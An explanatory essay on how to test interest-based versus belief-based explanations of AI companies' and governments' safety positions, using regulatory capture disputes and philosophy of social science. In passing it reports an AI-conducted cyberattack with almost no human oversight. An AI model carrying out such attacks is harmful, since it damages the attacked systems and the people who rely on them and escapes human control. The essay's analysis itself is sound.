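# Why AI developers and governments take safety positions: how to test explanations by interest

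## What interest-based accounts say about AI safety positions

A safety position is anything an AI developer or government says or does about the risks of AI and the rules for it, including declining to act. Commentators often give interest-based accounts of these positions, in which an actor takes a position because it serves the actor's interests in profit, market share, votes, security or influence. The main rival is the belief-based account, in which the actor takes the position because it believes what it says about the risk.

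Warnings from AI companies and their staff in September 2026 drew both kinds of explanation. Early that month Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist of OpenAI, wrote that no laboratory could align and monitor its systems well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. Jacob Coxon, a researcher at OpenAI's rival Anthropic, resigned publicly and accused both companies of gambling with people's lives. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on alignment (getting AI systems to pursue what their makers intend), replied that Coxon was right, and put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10%. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) gathered these statements. The heads of the two companies, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, were also asking for regulation and for independent tests before release. The Associated Press, in a story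 that ran as the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound alarm on AI safety*, suggested that they stood to gain political influence before the US midterm elections, and that both companies and their investors stood to make money from listing on the stock market. Anthropic replied that it had called for regulation for years, and OpenAI replied that it had recently paused training of its most advanced models.

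### The actors

Frontier developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind build the most capable models and mostly sell access to them without releasing the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). Open-weight developers, such as the Chinese lab Moonshot, publish the weights for anyone to download and modify. Chipmakers, above all Nvidia, sell hardware to both. Investors own stakes in all three kinds of company, and some investors advise governments. Governments buy and test AI, decide whether to regulate it, and compete with one another over it.

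Positions often suit the business of whoever takes them. According to Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026), Amodei called in July 2026 for mandatory safety testing and for tighter controls on the chips and techniques behind powerful Chinese open-weight models, which compete with Anthropic's closed ones. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, argued that open models give cybersecurity defenders more tools, but people who run open models also need chips, which Nvidia sells. It is harder to explain by interest why more than 1,200 employees of frontier laboratories signed a petition asking Washington to create international tools for slowing AI development, since they could lose a good deal from a slowdown.

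### Capture, advertising, investors and diversion

Regulatory capture occurs when an industry steers regulation to its own benefit at the public's expense. The R Street Institute, a think tank that favors free markets, described in April 2026 how this might work in AI. Compliance costs burden a small firm more than a large one that already employs lawyers and lobbyists. A large firm can therefore support a rule that burdens it, so long as the rule burdens its competitors more, and recover its compliance costs through market share or higher prices. Economists call this raising rivals' costs. At least the premise about staffing holds, as Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) noted that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic already have the lawyers and security teams.

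The best-known accusation came from David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then the White House's chief adviser on AI. On October 14, 2025, he wrote that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). He also blamed the company for a frenzy of state regulation that was hurting startups. According to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*, the background was probably Anthropic's support for SB 53, a California law that requires transparency from AI developers and protects whistleblowers. No other major AI company had publicly backed it.

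A week later, Amodei (2025) replied in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership* that SB 53 exempts companies with under $500 million in annual revenue, that Anthropic had proposed an early version of that exemption, and that startups are among Anthropic's most important customers. This is a decent answer to the charge about startups, at least for this bill, but it doesn't address the possibility that other rules would hurt larger rivals or developers who publish their model weights.

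That last possibility worries Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning who was at Meta when he first raised it. In November 2025 Anthropic reported a cyberattack that AI had carried out with almost no human oversight, and a US senator called for tougher rules. LeCun accused companies like Anthropic of using questionable studies to scare people into rules that would shut out open models, according to The Decoder's *LeCun accuses Anthropic of exploiting AI cyberattack fears for regulatory capture*. He had made a similar charge against a few leading companies in 2023, as Futurism reported. Amodei's stated reason for worrying about open weights is that developers who release them can no longer revoke access, update the safeguards or prevent misuse. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reported that reason and also noted that closed-model companies stand to gain from scrutiny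 of open ones. Both points are correct as far as they go. But the same fact, that nobody can recall published weights, supports the safety argument and makes open-weight developers the likely losers from a safety rule, so it can't settle whether safety or commercial interest moved Amodei.

Other critics see the warnings as advertising. John Thickstun of Cornell University, in the Hindustan Times' *When AI companies sell models and fear, read between the lines*, argued that when OpenAI calls its technology dangerous it is also telling people that the technology is powerful and deserves large investments. Thickstun dated the campaign to the announcement of an early OpenAI model, GPT-2, in 2019. Competitors use this account against each other. When Anthropic withheld its Mythos model from general release in April 2026, citing the model's skill at finding security flaws, and gave access to a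 small group of organizations, Altman likened it to announcing a bomb and then selling the shelter, in remarks that HotNews.ro's *Sam Altman compară modelul Mythos cu aruncarea unei bombe* carried. (Altman granted in the same interview that some of the safety concerns were legitimate.)

Harrison Rolfes, an analyst at the research firm PitchBook, told the Associated Press that caution makes a company look like the safest bet to shareholders and to firms such as Nvidia and Google that can supply it with computing power. On his account, caution also makes it harder for smaller competitors to grow. Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of AI hype, called OpenAI and Anthropic's talk of a slowdown "pre-IPO marketing" in Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic ramp up AI warnings as competition heats up*, shortly after both companies had filed preliminary papers for a share offering. The timing is suggestive,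 but according to the same report, OpenAI has called for an international AI authority since 2023, so the offerings can explain at most why the warnings intensified.

The advertising account and the investor account don't fit the same evidence, though they are easy to confuse. In Thickstun's advertising account, the warnings make the product look strong, while in Rolfes's investor account, they make the company look careful. In a September post, Hubinger admitted that Anthropic has no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. That might impress a customer who wants a powerful model, but it's an odd thing to tell an investor who wants the safest investment.

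Another interest-based explanation is that talk of extinction is a diversion. Sarah Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, told the Associated Press that it moves attention away from harms already under way, such as the military use of AI. People who take extinction seriously can hold a version of this view. Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024 over fears like Coxon's, complained in the same story that the companies' talk dissipates political will that could have gone into action.

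### Accounts aimed the other way

Interest can explain silence and reassurance about AI risk as well as alarm. In June 2025 Senator Chris Murphy, a Democrat, argued that companies that just want to make a profit were committing a "fraud" by claiming that regulation would make America lose an AI race to China (Axios, 2025). On such accounts, companies play down the risk, or play up the harm regulation would do, because regulation would cost them money.

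Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) interviewed 17 AI policy experts about regulatory capture in the United States for *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* The experts' main worry was capture that leaves AI without regulation, with weak regulation, or with regulation that favors some goals too heavily over others. Fifteen of the 17 interviews brought up agenda-setting, or influence over which questions policymakers take up. "Capture" can therefore mean too many rules or too few, and writers who use the word should say which they mean.

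People also explain AI safety positions by the interests of governments. President Trump has called talk of risks to humanity a "hoax" designed to help China, an interest-based account in which a foreign state benefits. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in September 2026 that America can't pause because China won't. Someone who distrusts the administration might answer that AI has been driving US economic growth, and that a government facing midterm elections would rather not slow it down. Bessent may also simply believe that falling behind China is the greater danger.

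Thickstun thinks OpenAI exaggerates danger in the hope of privileged treatment from regulators. In September 2026 Alex Bores, a New York legislator, pointed to the company's efforts to weaken or defeat state proposals for mandatory outside audits, and remarked that technology companies have long said one thing while paying lobbyists to do the opposite. Both charges could be true, since a company might want the standing it gains by warning of danger without having to undergo audits. But if we can find an interest to explain every position a company could take, the explanation risks being circular.

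### Bootleggers and Baptists

The economist Bruce Yandle had watched American businesses defend costly regulations that he expected them to hate. *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983) explained this using the example of laws that closed bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists supported the laws on moral grounds. Bootleggers, who sold liquor illegally, supported them because the laws shut down the legal competition for a day. *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect* (1999) added that lasting regulation of this sort needs both groups, because the Baptists give politicians a respectable reason to act and the bootleggers put up some of the money.

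Yandle's real-world example is the 1977 Clean Air Act, which required expensive scrubbers on every new coal-fired power plant, even those burning low-sulfur coal. Most environmental groups celebrated, and eastern producers of high-sulfur coal did too because the rule removed much of the advantage of cleaner western coal.

The investor Marc Andreessen applied the scheme to AI in June 2023, casting people who warn of catastrophe as Baptists and those who profit from the alarm as bootleggers (SiliconANGLE, 2023). The comparison doesn't show that the warnings are fake, though people sometimes read it that way. The Baptist wanted the bars closed before the bootlegger turned up and would still want them closed if no bootlegger profited. The R Street Institute, which opposes most of the rules in question, agrees that many safety advocates are undoubtedly sincere and that even the industry's side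 of such an alliance need not be cynical.

The metaphor fits AI less well in one respect. Yandle's two groups were separate people, whereas Anthropic sells AI and also employs many of those who warn about it, so a single company may be playing both roles. In his 1999 article, Yandle suggests telling the roles apart by looking at a rule's details. Baptists might also have backed a ban on *drinking* on Sundays, but bootleggers never would have, because they wanted less competition and just as much drinking.

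### Benefit, cause and truth

Sacks claims that the laws Anthropic supports hurt startups, to Anthropic's advantage, and that Anthropic supports them because of this advantage. Proving the first claim would not prove the second, because people often benefit from things they would have done anyway. An umbrella seller who forecasts rain gains if customers believe it, but may have made the forecast because the sky was dark. The second claim implies that without the advantage, Anthropic would not have supported the laws, or would have been less likely to.

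How much motive matters depends on the decision. A legislator voting on a bill may care mostly about its effects, and the R Street Institute argues that a bill that entrenches large firms does the same damage whatever its supporters intended. But motive matters a great deal to someone deciding how far to trust Anthropic's description of its own models.

Even a correct account of motive doesn't show that a warning is false. Rejecting a claim solely because of where it came from is the genetic fallacy. *Genetic Fallacy* (2018), a chapter in a handbook of bad arguments, says that the history of a claim may be informative without determining whether the claim is true. Origins do affect how much to rely on somebody's word. If a company reports an alarming test but withholds the details, its motives are a fair reason to discount the report. Once it publishes the method and the data, critics can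 check them. Likewise, Sacks's and LeCun's arguments about startups and open models may be right whatever the two have invested.

Evidence about what a company's people believe is also weak evidence about what the company gains and does, and vice versa. In *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, Albergotti (2025) drew on years of covering corporate spin to judge that Amodei and Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark "aren't faking it". The article also quotes the commentator Liron Shapira, who agrees that Anthropic's employees are genuinely worried but calls the company's mission hypocritical, since the company benefits from presenting safety as a problem while it continues to build AI. These judgments don't conflict, because the charge of hypocrisy is about the company and not about its employees' beliefs.

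### The belief-based account

According to the belief-based account, Anthropic and OpenAI warn about AI because their leaders think it is dangerous. This could be true even if the leaders are wrong or gain from saying so. The account also applies to people who oppose safety rules. Huang may sincerely think that concentrating AI in a few companies is the greater threat, and Sacks may sincerely think that the predictions of catastrophe have failed.

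*AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) defends people who warn about AI risk against cynical explanations of their motives. Researchers with no company affiliation are about as worried as those inside the companies, and some people have given up large sums to leave and voice their concern. Company leaders also expressed the fear before they had companies that could profit from it. Amodei was debating the risk from superintelligence in 2013, when he worked outside the technology industry and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic existed. Alexander concludes that the cynical stories are "clearly false". That seems about right for the story that executives made up the danger to sell shares. The evidence is much less useful for explaining why a company with a real fear asks for one rule rather than another, or why it speaks up in a particular month.

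The obvious objection is that people who believed AI was dangerous would stop building it. The companies answer that if one of them stopped alone, a less careful developer would take the lead, so they ask governments and rivals to slow down together. That answer is coherent, but it is also convenient, because it lets a company keep warning about AI while earning revenue from it.

Both accounts can be partly true of one decision. In July 2026 OpenAI endorsed a Massachusetts safety bill. An earlier version, endorsed by Anthropic, had required independent testing every six months, but the version OpenAI endorsed did not. Belief could explain why OpenAI wanted a bill at all, and cost could explain why it preferred that version. Participants occasionally say which motive mattered more. In 2023 Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, explained why the company no longer published its models.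 He expected that the models would one day make it easy to cause great harm, but said that for the time being safety was "not yet as salient a reason as the competitive side" (quoted in Fortune, 2023).

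## Why such explanations can be circular, and the replies to that charge

Suppose a state legislature is considering a bill that would make developers pay for outside audits of their largest AI models, and a big developer supports it. A commentator calls this support self-serving because audits would hurt smaller rivals more than the company. If the company had opposed the bill, the same commentator could have called that self-serving because audits cost money and delay releases. Self-interest could easily have explained silence too, since a company may not want to annoy its customers or the legislature.

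Any of these explanations might be correct. The commentator arrives at them by observing the company's position, looking for a benefit that the position could bring, and inferring that the company has an interest in that benefit. She then says that the company took the position because of that interest. But her only evidence that the company cared more about hurting rivals than about the cost of the audits is its support for the bill, which is what she set out to explain.

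Inferring a cause from its effect can be sound. Someone who finds deer tracks in the snow infers that a deer passed, and the deer explains the tracks. This inference is reasonable because few other things leave tracks of that shape, and a deer also leaves droppings and bitten twigs that anyone can look for. By contrast, many motives could lead a company to support an audit bill. The commentator would have a stronger case if she named something else that her favored motive should lead to, such as lobbying against an exemption for small firms, and then checked whether it happened.

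The belief-based account can go round the same circle. Someone may say that the company supports the bill because it sincerely fears its own models, and offer the support as proof of the sincerity. (Had the company opposed the bill, it could have sincerely believed that audits give false assurance.)

### Sen on interests that no choice can contradict

The economist Amartya Sen (1977), in *Rational Fools*, described a version of this circle that economists had built into their definitions. If a person chooses x when she could have had y, the economist says she has "revealed" a preference for x over y. The economist then assigns x a higher number, called a utility, than y, so that u(x) > u(y). It follows that she chose the option with the most utility, but this only repeats that she chose x, because the economist based the numbers on her choice.

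The problem comes from then reading "utility" as the person's own interest. On that reading, anyone who chooses consistently counts as selfish, whether she is, in Sen's words, "a single-minded egoist or a raving altruist". Sen called this "definitional egoism" and noted that the preacher Joseph Butler was already arguing against it in sermons in the 1720s.

Employees of frontier laboratories petitioned Washington for tools to slow AI down, although a slowdown could cost them a lot of money. A cynic can still argue that they must have valued a clear conscience more than their shares, so signing served their interests. This argument keeps the interest-based explanation only by counting conscience as an interest. The explanation is then compatible with the view that the employees signed out of fear for humanity.

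Sen didn't think the economists' theory was completely empty. It requires people to be consistent, and a person who picks x over y on Monday and y over x on Tuesday has either broken the rule or changed her preferences. In practice it is hard to tell which. People like variety, so a single choice may be the wrong thing to look at, and a change of taste becomes more plausible as more time passes between two choices. Sen guessed that a poll of economists would find some who thought the theory unfalsifiable, some who thought it falsifiable but not yet falsified, and some who thought it plainly false.

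A company that asks for regulation one year and lobbies against it the next raises a similar difficulty. It may have been insincere in one of those years, or its interests may have changed, perhaps because it went from challenger to market leader. If an analyst can assume a change of interests whenever she needs one, she gives up the only test that the definition allows.

Choices aren't the only evidence of what people want, and a choice can be a compromise in which personal welfare is only one consideration. Sen also warned against concluding that people are selfish because they don't act for the general good. The nineteenth-century economist Francis Edgeworth had drawn that conclusion about people at war or in trade. But people can act out of loyalty to family, friends, colleagues, a profession or a class. So a critic who shows that a laboratory's leaders aren't acting for all humanity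 hasn't yet shown that they are acting for profit.

### The dispute over interests in science

Sociologists of science have had the most thorough argument about whether interests explain positions. In the 1970s a group at the University of Edinburgh, including Barry Barnes and Donald MacKenzie, set out to explain why scientists accept the theories they do. They called their approach the Strong Program, and it relied heavily on scientists' goals and interests.

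MacKenzie began as a mathematics student who wanted to write the history of statistics as a new specialty. As he recalled in an interview with Pablo Schyfter, *STS and its Challenging Obligations* (2018), he soon learned that Francis Galton, Karl Pearson and R.A. Fisher, the leaders of three successive generations of British statisticians, had all been eugenicists. They wanted to improve the human population through selective breeding. He decided the interesting question was how this commitment had affected their mathematics.

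One of MacKenzie's cases was a quarrel between Pearson and George Yule over nominal variables, such as eye color, which sort things into categories without measuring them. For measured quantities such as height, statisticians already had the correlation coefficient, which shows how closely two quantities vary together. Pearson wanted to be able to compare measures for categories directly with that coefficient, and he devised a series of measures for this purpose. Yule was content with a looser collection of methods. According to MacKenzie, Pearson needed comparable numbers for his research in eugenics, while Yule did no such research and had no similar need.

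According to the philosopher Petri Ylikoski's *Understanding Interests and Causal Explanation* (2001), MacKenzie argued that Pearson's political goals shaped his scientific goals, which in turn shaped his technical work. On this account, if Pearson hadn't been committed to eugenics, he would not have chosen the same research topics and so would not have developed the same methods. MacKenzie wanted to show that social interests had helped to produce statistics that nobody now regards as false or fabricated, and he didn't claim that Pearson fudged his results.

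MacKenzie's explanation isn't circular, because he could establish that Pearson was a eugenicist without looking at which measure of association he preferred. He could also compare Pearson with Yule, who lacked that commitment and took a different view. And he noted that Pearson lost interest in measures of association once his practical concerns moved elsewhere. Ylikoski grants that another explanation might still fit the history better, but a historian who wanted to overturn MacKenzie's would know what evidence to look for.

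Barnes and MacKenzie also studied the dispute between the biometricians, who approached heredity by measuring variation across populations, and the early followers of Mendel. Barnes wrote in 1977 that in a scientific controversy one should always look first to technical factors and narrow professional interests. He thought these weren't enough in this case, because the two sides had the same evidence, their training didn't differ enough to account for the split, and no technical reason prevented them from waiting for more data. He and MacKenzie turned to wider social interests only after ruling out these explanations. Few people who write about the motives of AI companies rule out technical and professional explanations first.

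Steve Woolgar, another sociologist of science, attacked the whole approach in 1981, in *Interests and explanation in the social study of science*. He objected that analysts construct the interests they claim to find. An analyst selects from what scientists said and did, constructs an interest from the selection, and then presents it as something that was there all along, causing the behavior. Woolgar also complained that such accounts treat interests as causes that are themselves uncaused, and scientists as "interest dopes" who merely act them out.

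The objection has some force in AI policy, where people use accusations about motive to win disputes. When Sacks accused Anthropic of a strategy of regulatory capture, he was trying to weaken a company whose policies he opposed. Altman was talking about a competitor when he likened the handling of Mythos to selling bomb shelters. A commentator who bases an account of Anthropic's interest on remarks like these is mostly repeating what its opponents say.

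Barnes and MacKenzie each replied to Woolgar in *Social Studies of Science*, which printed a further piece by him, *Critique and criticism* (1981), straight after their replies. The historian Steven Shapin later summed up the exchange in *Here and Everywhere* (1995), though as a former member of the Edinburgh group he was hardly neutral. According to Shapin, Woolgar's side discovered that the accounts contained theoretical entities such as interests, and announced that nobody could ever explain science definitively. He says Barnes's side was bemused that anyone had expected an account free of theory, or had taken one to be definitive.

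Barnes could accept that analysts construct interests but deny that this matters much. A doctor constructs a diagnosis from symptoms and test results, and the patient may still have the disease. Ylikoski also cites Barnes's reply as an answer to a confusion between a person's interests, her beliefs about them and what she says about them in public. People may talk about their interests differently from one week to the next while the interests stay the same. In the book he published that year, MacKenzie pointed out that pursuing goals doesn't make scientists biased or unscientific. This makes the explanation somewhat less insulting but doesn't show that a given interest had an effect.

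### When an interest explanation is an ordinary causal one

Ylikoski defends explanations by interest as ordinary causal explanations, which identify what made the difference between what happened and a specific alternative. He distinguishes several ways an interest can make that difference, including through the actor's own calculation, and thinks each is respectable if the analyst states it precisely.

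He defines a person's interests as the things that help her achieve her goals. Whether something helps her is a fact about her circumstances, so she can be wrong about her own interests or unaware of them. Some things, most obviously money, help with nearly any goal. An analyst can therefore know that a company has an interest in revenue before the company says anything about AI risk. This is a good answer to the suggestion that interests are always inferred from behavior.

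Ylikoski's reply to the charge that interests are unmoved movers is that every explanation takes something for granted. A historian who explains Pearson's statistics by his eugenics can go on to ask why Pearson became a eugenicist. Ylikoski thinks Woolgar was really objecting to explanation in general. That seems right, and it means the objection can't be used against interests alone. If we have to give up explanations by interest because analysts construct the interests, we have to give up explanations by belief as well. We would then have to drop the claim that Amodei warns about AI because he is afraid of it, along with the claim that he does so because he wants to sell it.

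But the defense has conditions that many interest-based accounts of AI policy don't meet. If an action serves an interest only by coincidence, the interest doesn't explain the action. Even an interest the actor knows and cares about may not be the reason she acted. If an action serves two of her goals, Ylikoski says, an analyst can't pick one merely because it fits. He needs to know what other interests she has and how she behaves when they conflict. Anthropic's support for scrutiny of open-weight models fits both a fear of misuse and a wish to hold back competitors, so the useful evidence would come from cases in which the company's safety and competitive interests conflict.

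Sometimes the word "interest" adds nothing. Ylikoski gives the example of a historian who wrote of "cognitive, metaphysical and social interests" where he could have said "goals" or "preferences". MacKenzie did the same when he described Pearson's interest in making measures for categories resemble measures for quantities, which was just Pearson's goal. The claim "Anthropic has an interest in regulation" often has this problem. It restates Anthropic's position if it means only that Anthropic wants regulation, but researchers can investigate it if it means that a particular rule would raise Anthropic's market share.

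Ylikoski also concedes that the charge of triviality is partly valid, because members of the Strong Program never limited the kinds of interest they would accept and filled in the phrase "goals and interests" differently for each case. He defends this by arguing that historical research, not theory, should decide which interests mattered. That defense is reasonable for a historian who spends years on one dispute. It is weaker for a commentator who has to explain a company's announcement the same day, because when any kind of interest is allowed, it is very easy to find one that fits.

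Still, the sociologists could tell when an explanation failed, which they could not have done if their reasoning had been circular. In the late 1970s several of them tried to explain scientific positions by the scientists' social class. Ylikoski reports that they dropped the idea after their own case studies showed that it explained little about the details of scientific episodes, and class interests had vanished from the field's literature by the early 1980s.

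### The symmetry principle

The Strong Program is best known for its principle of symmetry, which requires analysts to give the same kind of explanation for positions they think are true as for positions they think are false. Shapin recounts that scholars had almost universally assumed that sociology could explain scientific errors but not genuine knowledge, because the evidence was enough to explain why people accepted a correct theory.

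Scientists often reason this way about their opponents. According to Ylikoski, they tend to treat their own view as the natural result of the evidence, so that only the other side's view seems to need explaining, and they explain it by incompetence or career interests. Part of the purpose is to discredit the opponent. (They don't always do this, and sometimes say that the data were thin and that both sides were reasonable.)

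People arguing about AI often use interest to explain only the views of those they disagree with. Someone who expects a catastrophe may attribute Huang's optimism to Nvidia's chip sales, but Hubinger's estimate of the risk to what Hubinger knows about AI. Someone who thinks the danger is nonsense may attribute Hubinger's estimate to Anthropic's marketing needs, but Huang's view to his knowledge of the industry. To treat the two men symmetrically, they would ask what each stands to gain, what he has seen and how he reasons about it.

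Symmetry doesn't require the same answer for both. Interest could explain a good deal about one position and very little about the other. Shapin is explicit that using the same methods to explain two beliefs doesn't commit the analyst to calling them equally true. Symmetry does rule out the popular shortcut of deciding that a warning is false and concluding that some interest must be behind it. People often believe false things honestly, for reasons they consider good even if the analyst doesn't.

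Members of the Strong Program argued that the parties to a scientific dispute share the same world, so the world can't explain why they differ. This argument applies poorly to AI, because the parties to a dispute about AI may have seen different things. For example, Anthropic's staff worked with Mythos while most of the company's critics could not. Ylikoski warns that even scientists with the same interests can disagree because they have seen different data or trust different methods. So it makes sense to follow Barnes's advice and check what each side knew before asking what it stood to gain.

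### Assuming, avoiding or testing reasons

Nobody can perceive another person's reasons directly. In *Why did they do that?* (2015), the political scientist Joseph O'Mahoney argued that scholars of international relations respond to this problem by assuming reasons, avoiding them or testing them, and that they often confuse the three.

Scholars who assume a reason start with a puzzling action and suppose a motive that would make sense of it. For instance, they might suppose that political leaders want to stay in office, and show how a foreign policy would follow. O'Mahoney argues that this yields only a possible explanation of the action, and that others may work as well. The action doesn't support the assumed reason, because the scholar chose the reason to fit the action. A scholar who is only assuming a reason also can't quote the leader's own words in support of it, because that would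 treat the reason as a question of evidence, and contrary quotations would then count too.

An assumed reason can be clever, widely accepted and wrong. In 1994 James Fearon proposed that leaders make their threats believable by making them in public, because voters will punish a leader who backs down. This idea of "audience costs" solved several puzzles and inspired a large literature. Marc Trachtenberg later studied a set of historical crises and found that this calculation had not motivated the governments involved. Jack Snyder and Erica Borghard found "hardly any" evidence of it in crises after 1945. Raising rivals' costs is a similarly neat explanation of why a company would ask for rules that burden it, which is a reason to investigate whether a particular AI company thought that way.

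Other scholars explain outcomes without appealing to anyone's reasons. Fearon and David Laitin found that civil wars are more likely to break out in mountainous countries, where governments find it harder to root out rebels. The finding is compatible with many different reasons for rebelling. The R Street Institute likewise argues that some AI bills entrench large firms whatever their supporters intend. This argument isn't circular, because it doesn't depend on the supporters' reasons.

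The drawback is that we know less about what people will do next. As O'Mahoney points out, rebels who retreat to the mountains to regroup may be harder to settle with than rebels who hide there because they want to surrender but fear for their lives. Likewise, a developer that backs audits to burden small rivals might lose enthusiasm once the legislature exempts small firms, whereas one that is worried about its own models should keep supporting audits.

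O'Mahoney prefers to test explanations against what people say, what else they do and their situation. He favors the reason that fits several unrelated kinds of evidence, a quality philosophers call consilience. He would accept a stated reason unless there is specific evidence of dishonesty, and he doesn't think private documents are automatically more honest than public ones.

Many people who write about AI companies would find that naive. But O'Mahoney notices that blanket distrust of stated motives is itself close to circular. Its premise is that we can't know people's real motives because they have a motive to misrepresent them. Somebody who dismisses everything Altman says about risk on the ground that he really wants investment is claiming to know his real motive, and needs evidence for that. One can accept this and still think O'Mahoney's default is too generous to a company about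 to sell shares. The sensible course is to give such a company's statements little weight either way, rather than treat them as proof of the opposite.

### Deriving preferences before looking at behavior

An actor's behavior often doesn't show what it prefers. A developer may support a weak audit bill because it likes the bill, or because it expects a stronger one if the weak one fails. Frieden (1999), in *Actors and Preferences in International Relations*, proposed deriving preferences from a prior theory instead of from behavior. In the example that O'Mahoney takes from him, the analyst assumes that firms want to maximize profit, works out how a trade policy would affect the profits of a certain type of firm, and concludes, without using the firm's actual lobbying as evidence, which policy that type of firm should prefer.

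O'Mahoney argues that the derived preference deserves only as much confidence as the assumption about profit behind it, so deriving it is a more elaborate way of assuming a reason. He also objects that Frieden treats preferences as essential to explanation while holding that nobody can observe them apart from outcomes.

Both men have a point, but they address different worries. Frieden's procedure does break the circle, because the derived preference can conflict with what the firm later does. In the audit bill example, if the commentator works out in advance that audits would cost the big developer more than they would cost its rivals, with no gain in sales to make up for it, then the developer's support for the bill counts against the profit explanation. She can no longer treat both support and opposition as evidence for it. But if the developer does what is most profitable, O'Mahoney's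 objection applies, since a developer with quite different reasons might have done the same.

### What the charge proves

An interest-based explanation fails as circular when the only evidence for the interest is the position it is meant to explain. For example, a commentator might say of an AI company, "They warn about extinction, so there must be something in it for them." The commentator may still have guessed right, so anyone who claims the company spoke from conviction needs evidence too.

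The charge of circularity doesn't apply to an interest that we can establish separately. Sacks said that the rules Anthropic favored were hurting startups, and anyone can read SB 53 to see which companies it covers. His accusation was specific enough that Amodei could answer it by citing the law's exemption for smaller companies.

An interest can be established without circular reasoning and still have had nothing to do with the decision. O'Mahoney gives the example of a study in which Beth Simmons and Allison Danner argued that some governments fighting civil wars joined the International Criminal Court to make their promises of peace believable, since a return to war could now lead to their prosecution. Their evidence was that these states were in civil wars, which they could establish without knowing who had joined. But a government in a civil war might also join to gain a bargaining chip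 in trade talks or to attract foreign support against the rebels, and we can't tell from the war alone which motive it had. The same problem applies to the share offerings that OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing in 2026. The filings show, independently of the companies' warnings, that both had investors to impress, but a company that was truly frightened of its own models could have filed the same papers.

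## Stating the explanation so that it could turn out false

An interest-based explanation is circular unless some finding could count against it. The first step is to write the explanation as one sentence that states five things: who took the position, what the position was, what alternative it is being compared with, whose interest it served, and the pathway by which that interest led to it. The pathway might be a calculation by executives, for example, or hiring people whose opinions suit the interest.

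When AI companies warn of danger, people often remark that "they say it for the money". The remark leaves most of the five parts blank, and someone who makes it could mean any of these:

1. OpenAI's executives endorsed the version of the 2026 Massachusetts safety bill without independent tests every six months, rather than the earlier version with them, because they worked out that the tests would reduce the company's profits.
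2. Anthropic's leaders believe that a careful company should keep building frontier models, rather than stop, because they own shares that would lose value if it stopped, and this has colored their reading of the arguments.
3. Most of Anthropic's policy staff want tighter scrutiny of open-weight models, rather than no special scrutiny, because open models compete with Anthropic's products and its managers prefer to hire people who already want it.

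Any one of these hypotheses could be false while the other two are true. The claim about OpenAI fails if the company was going to run such tests anyway, or if its executives never considered the cost. The claim about Anthropic's leaders fails if they would have reached the same view without owning any shares. Amodei's worry about superintelligence in 2013 doesn't settle this, because a worried person could favor either building or stopping. The claim about the policy staff fails if managers ignore applicants' views on open models, even if the staff all agree, since they may have come to agree after they arrived.

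"The money" also means something different in each sentence: OpenAI's profit in one, the leaders' personal wealth in another and Anthropic's sales in the last. A company's interests can conflict with its employees' interests, and different parts of a government can have conflicting interests too. Unlike a president's party, for example, a career official at a testing agency doesn't have to face the midterm elections.

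One interest can also be a means to another. O'Mahoney borrows an example from the political scientist David Baldwin, in which a government puts a tariff on cars to reduce Japanese imports, in order to support the price of American cars, keep the American car industry alive, promote the national interest, and so on. A developer might similarly want revenue so that it can stay at the frontier, and want to stay at the frontier so that it can make AI safer. A critic who says the company acts for money and a defender who says it acts for safety could then both be right. To disagree with the defender, the critic has to add a claim, such as that the company would keep pursuing revenue even if revenue no longer helped safety.

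### Rather than what?

Ylikoski introduces his account of explanation with an old joke. A prison priest asks the bank robber Willie Sutton why he robbed banks, and Sutton replies, "Well, that's where the money is." The priest wanted to know why Sutton robbed banks rather than leading an honest life, but Sutton explained why he robbed banks rather than gas stations or grocery stores.

In Ylikoski's account, every explanation answers a question of the form "why this rather than that?" by identifying what made the difference. The two alternatives must exclude each other. "Why did Anthropic warn the public rather than lobby in private?" is a poor question because a company can do both. The analyst should also be able to describe the mechanism that produced one outcome and not the other.

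"Why did OpenAI support a safety bill?" could mean why the company talks about risk rather than keeping quiet, why it endorsed a bill in July 2026 rather than a year earlier, or why it endorsed the version without six-monthly tests rather than the version with them. A fear that its leaders have held for years could explain why they talk about risk. It can't by itself explain the timing, because they had the same fear the year before. It also can't explain why they chose one version over the other when both address the fear, unless they also thought the tests were useless.

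Ylikoski thinks that many explanations that seem to compete actually answer different questions. This is probably true of many arguments about AI companies. One person points to the executives' long record of worry, another points to a clause that lobbyists wanted removed, and each thinks they have refuted the other.

The philosopher James Robert Brown argued that scientists' interests can't explain why they chose a particular theory, because infinitely many imaginable theories would have served the same interests just as well. David Bloor, a leading member of the Strong Program, replied that people choose among the theories that actually exist. Ylikoski sides with Bloor, and the reply makes the AI policy analyst's job much easier. She only has to show that the bill OpenAI endorsed was more profitable than the other available options, not that it was the most profitable bill anyone could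 have drafted. But Ylikoski also points out that an interest can't explain a choice between two available options that serve it equally well. If OpenAI would have earned just as much with no bill as with the weaker bill it endorsed, profit doesn't explain why it endorsed that bill instead of staying out of the matter.

### Deliberate calculation

In the most familiar pathway, the people in charge estimate what each option would do for them and pick the best. People who accuse a company of raising rivals' costs usually assume this pathway, since somebody at the company has to notice that a rule would hurt competitors more than the company itself.

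Ylikoski separates four questions about a person's action: what she intended, what she expected to happen, which expected effects she took into account, and which effects she noticed afterward. Effects she noticed only afterward can't explain why she acted. If Anthropic's executives discovered only after SB 53 became law that it was hurting a competitor, that harm would not explain their support for the bill. Even if they had foreseen the harm, they might have given it no weight, and then it still would not explain their support.

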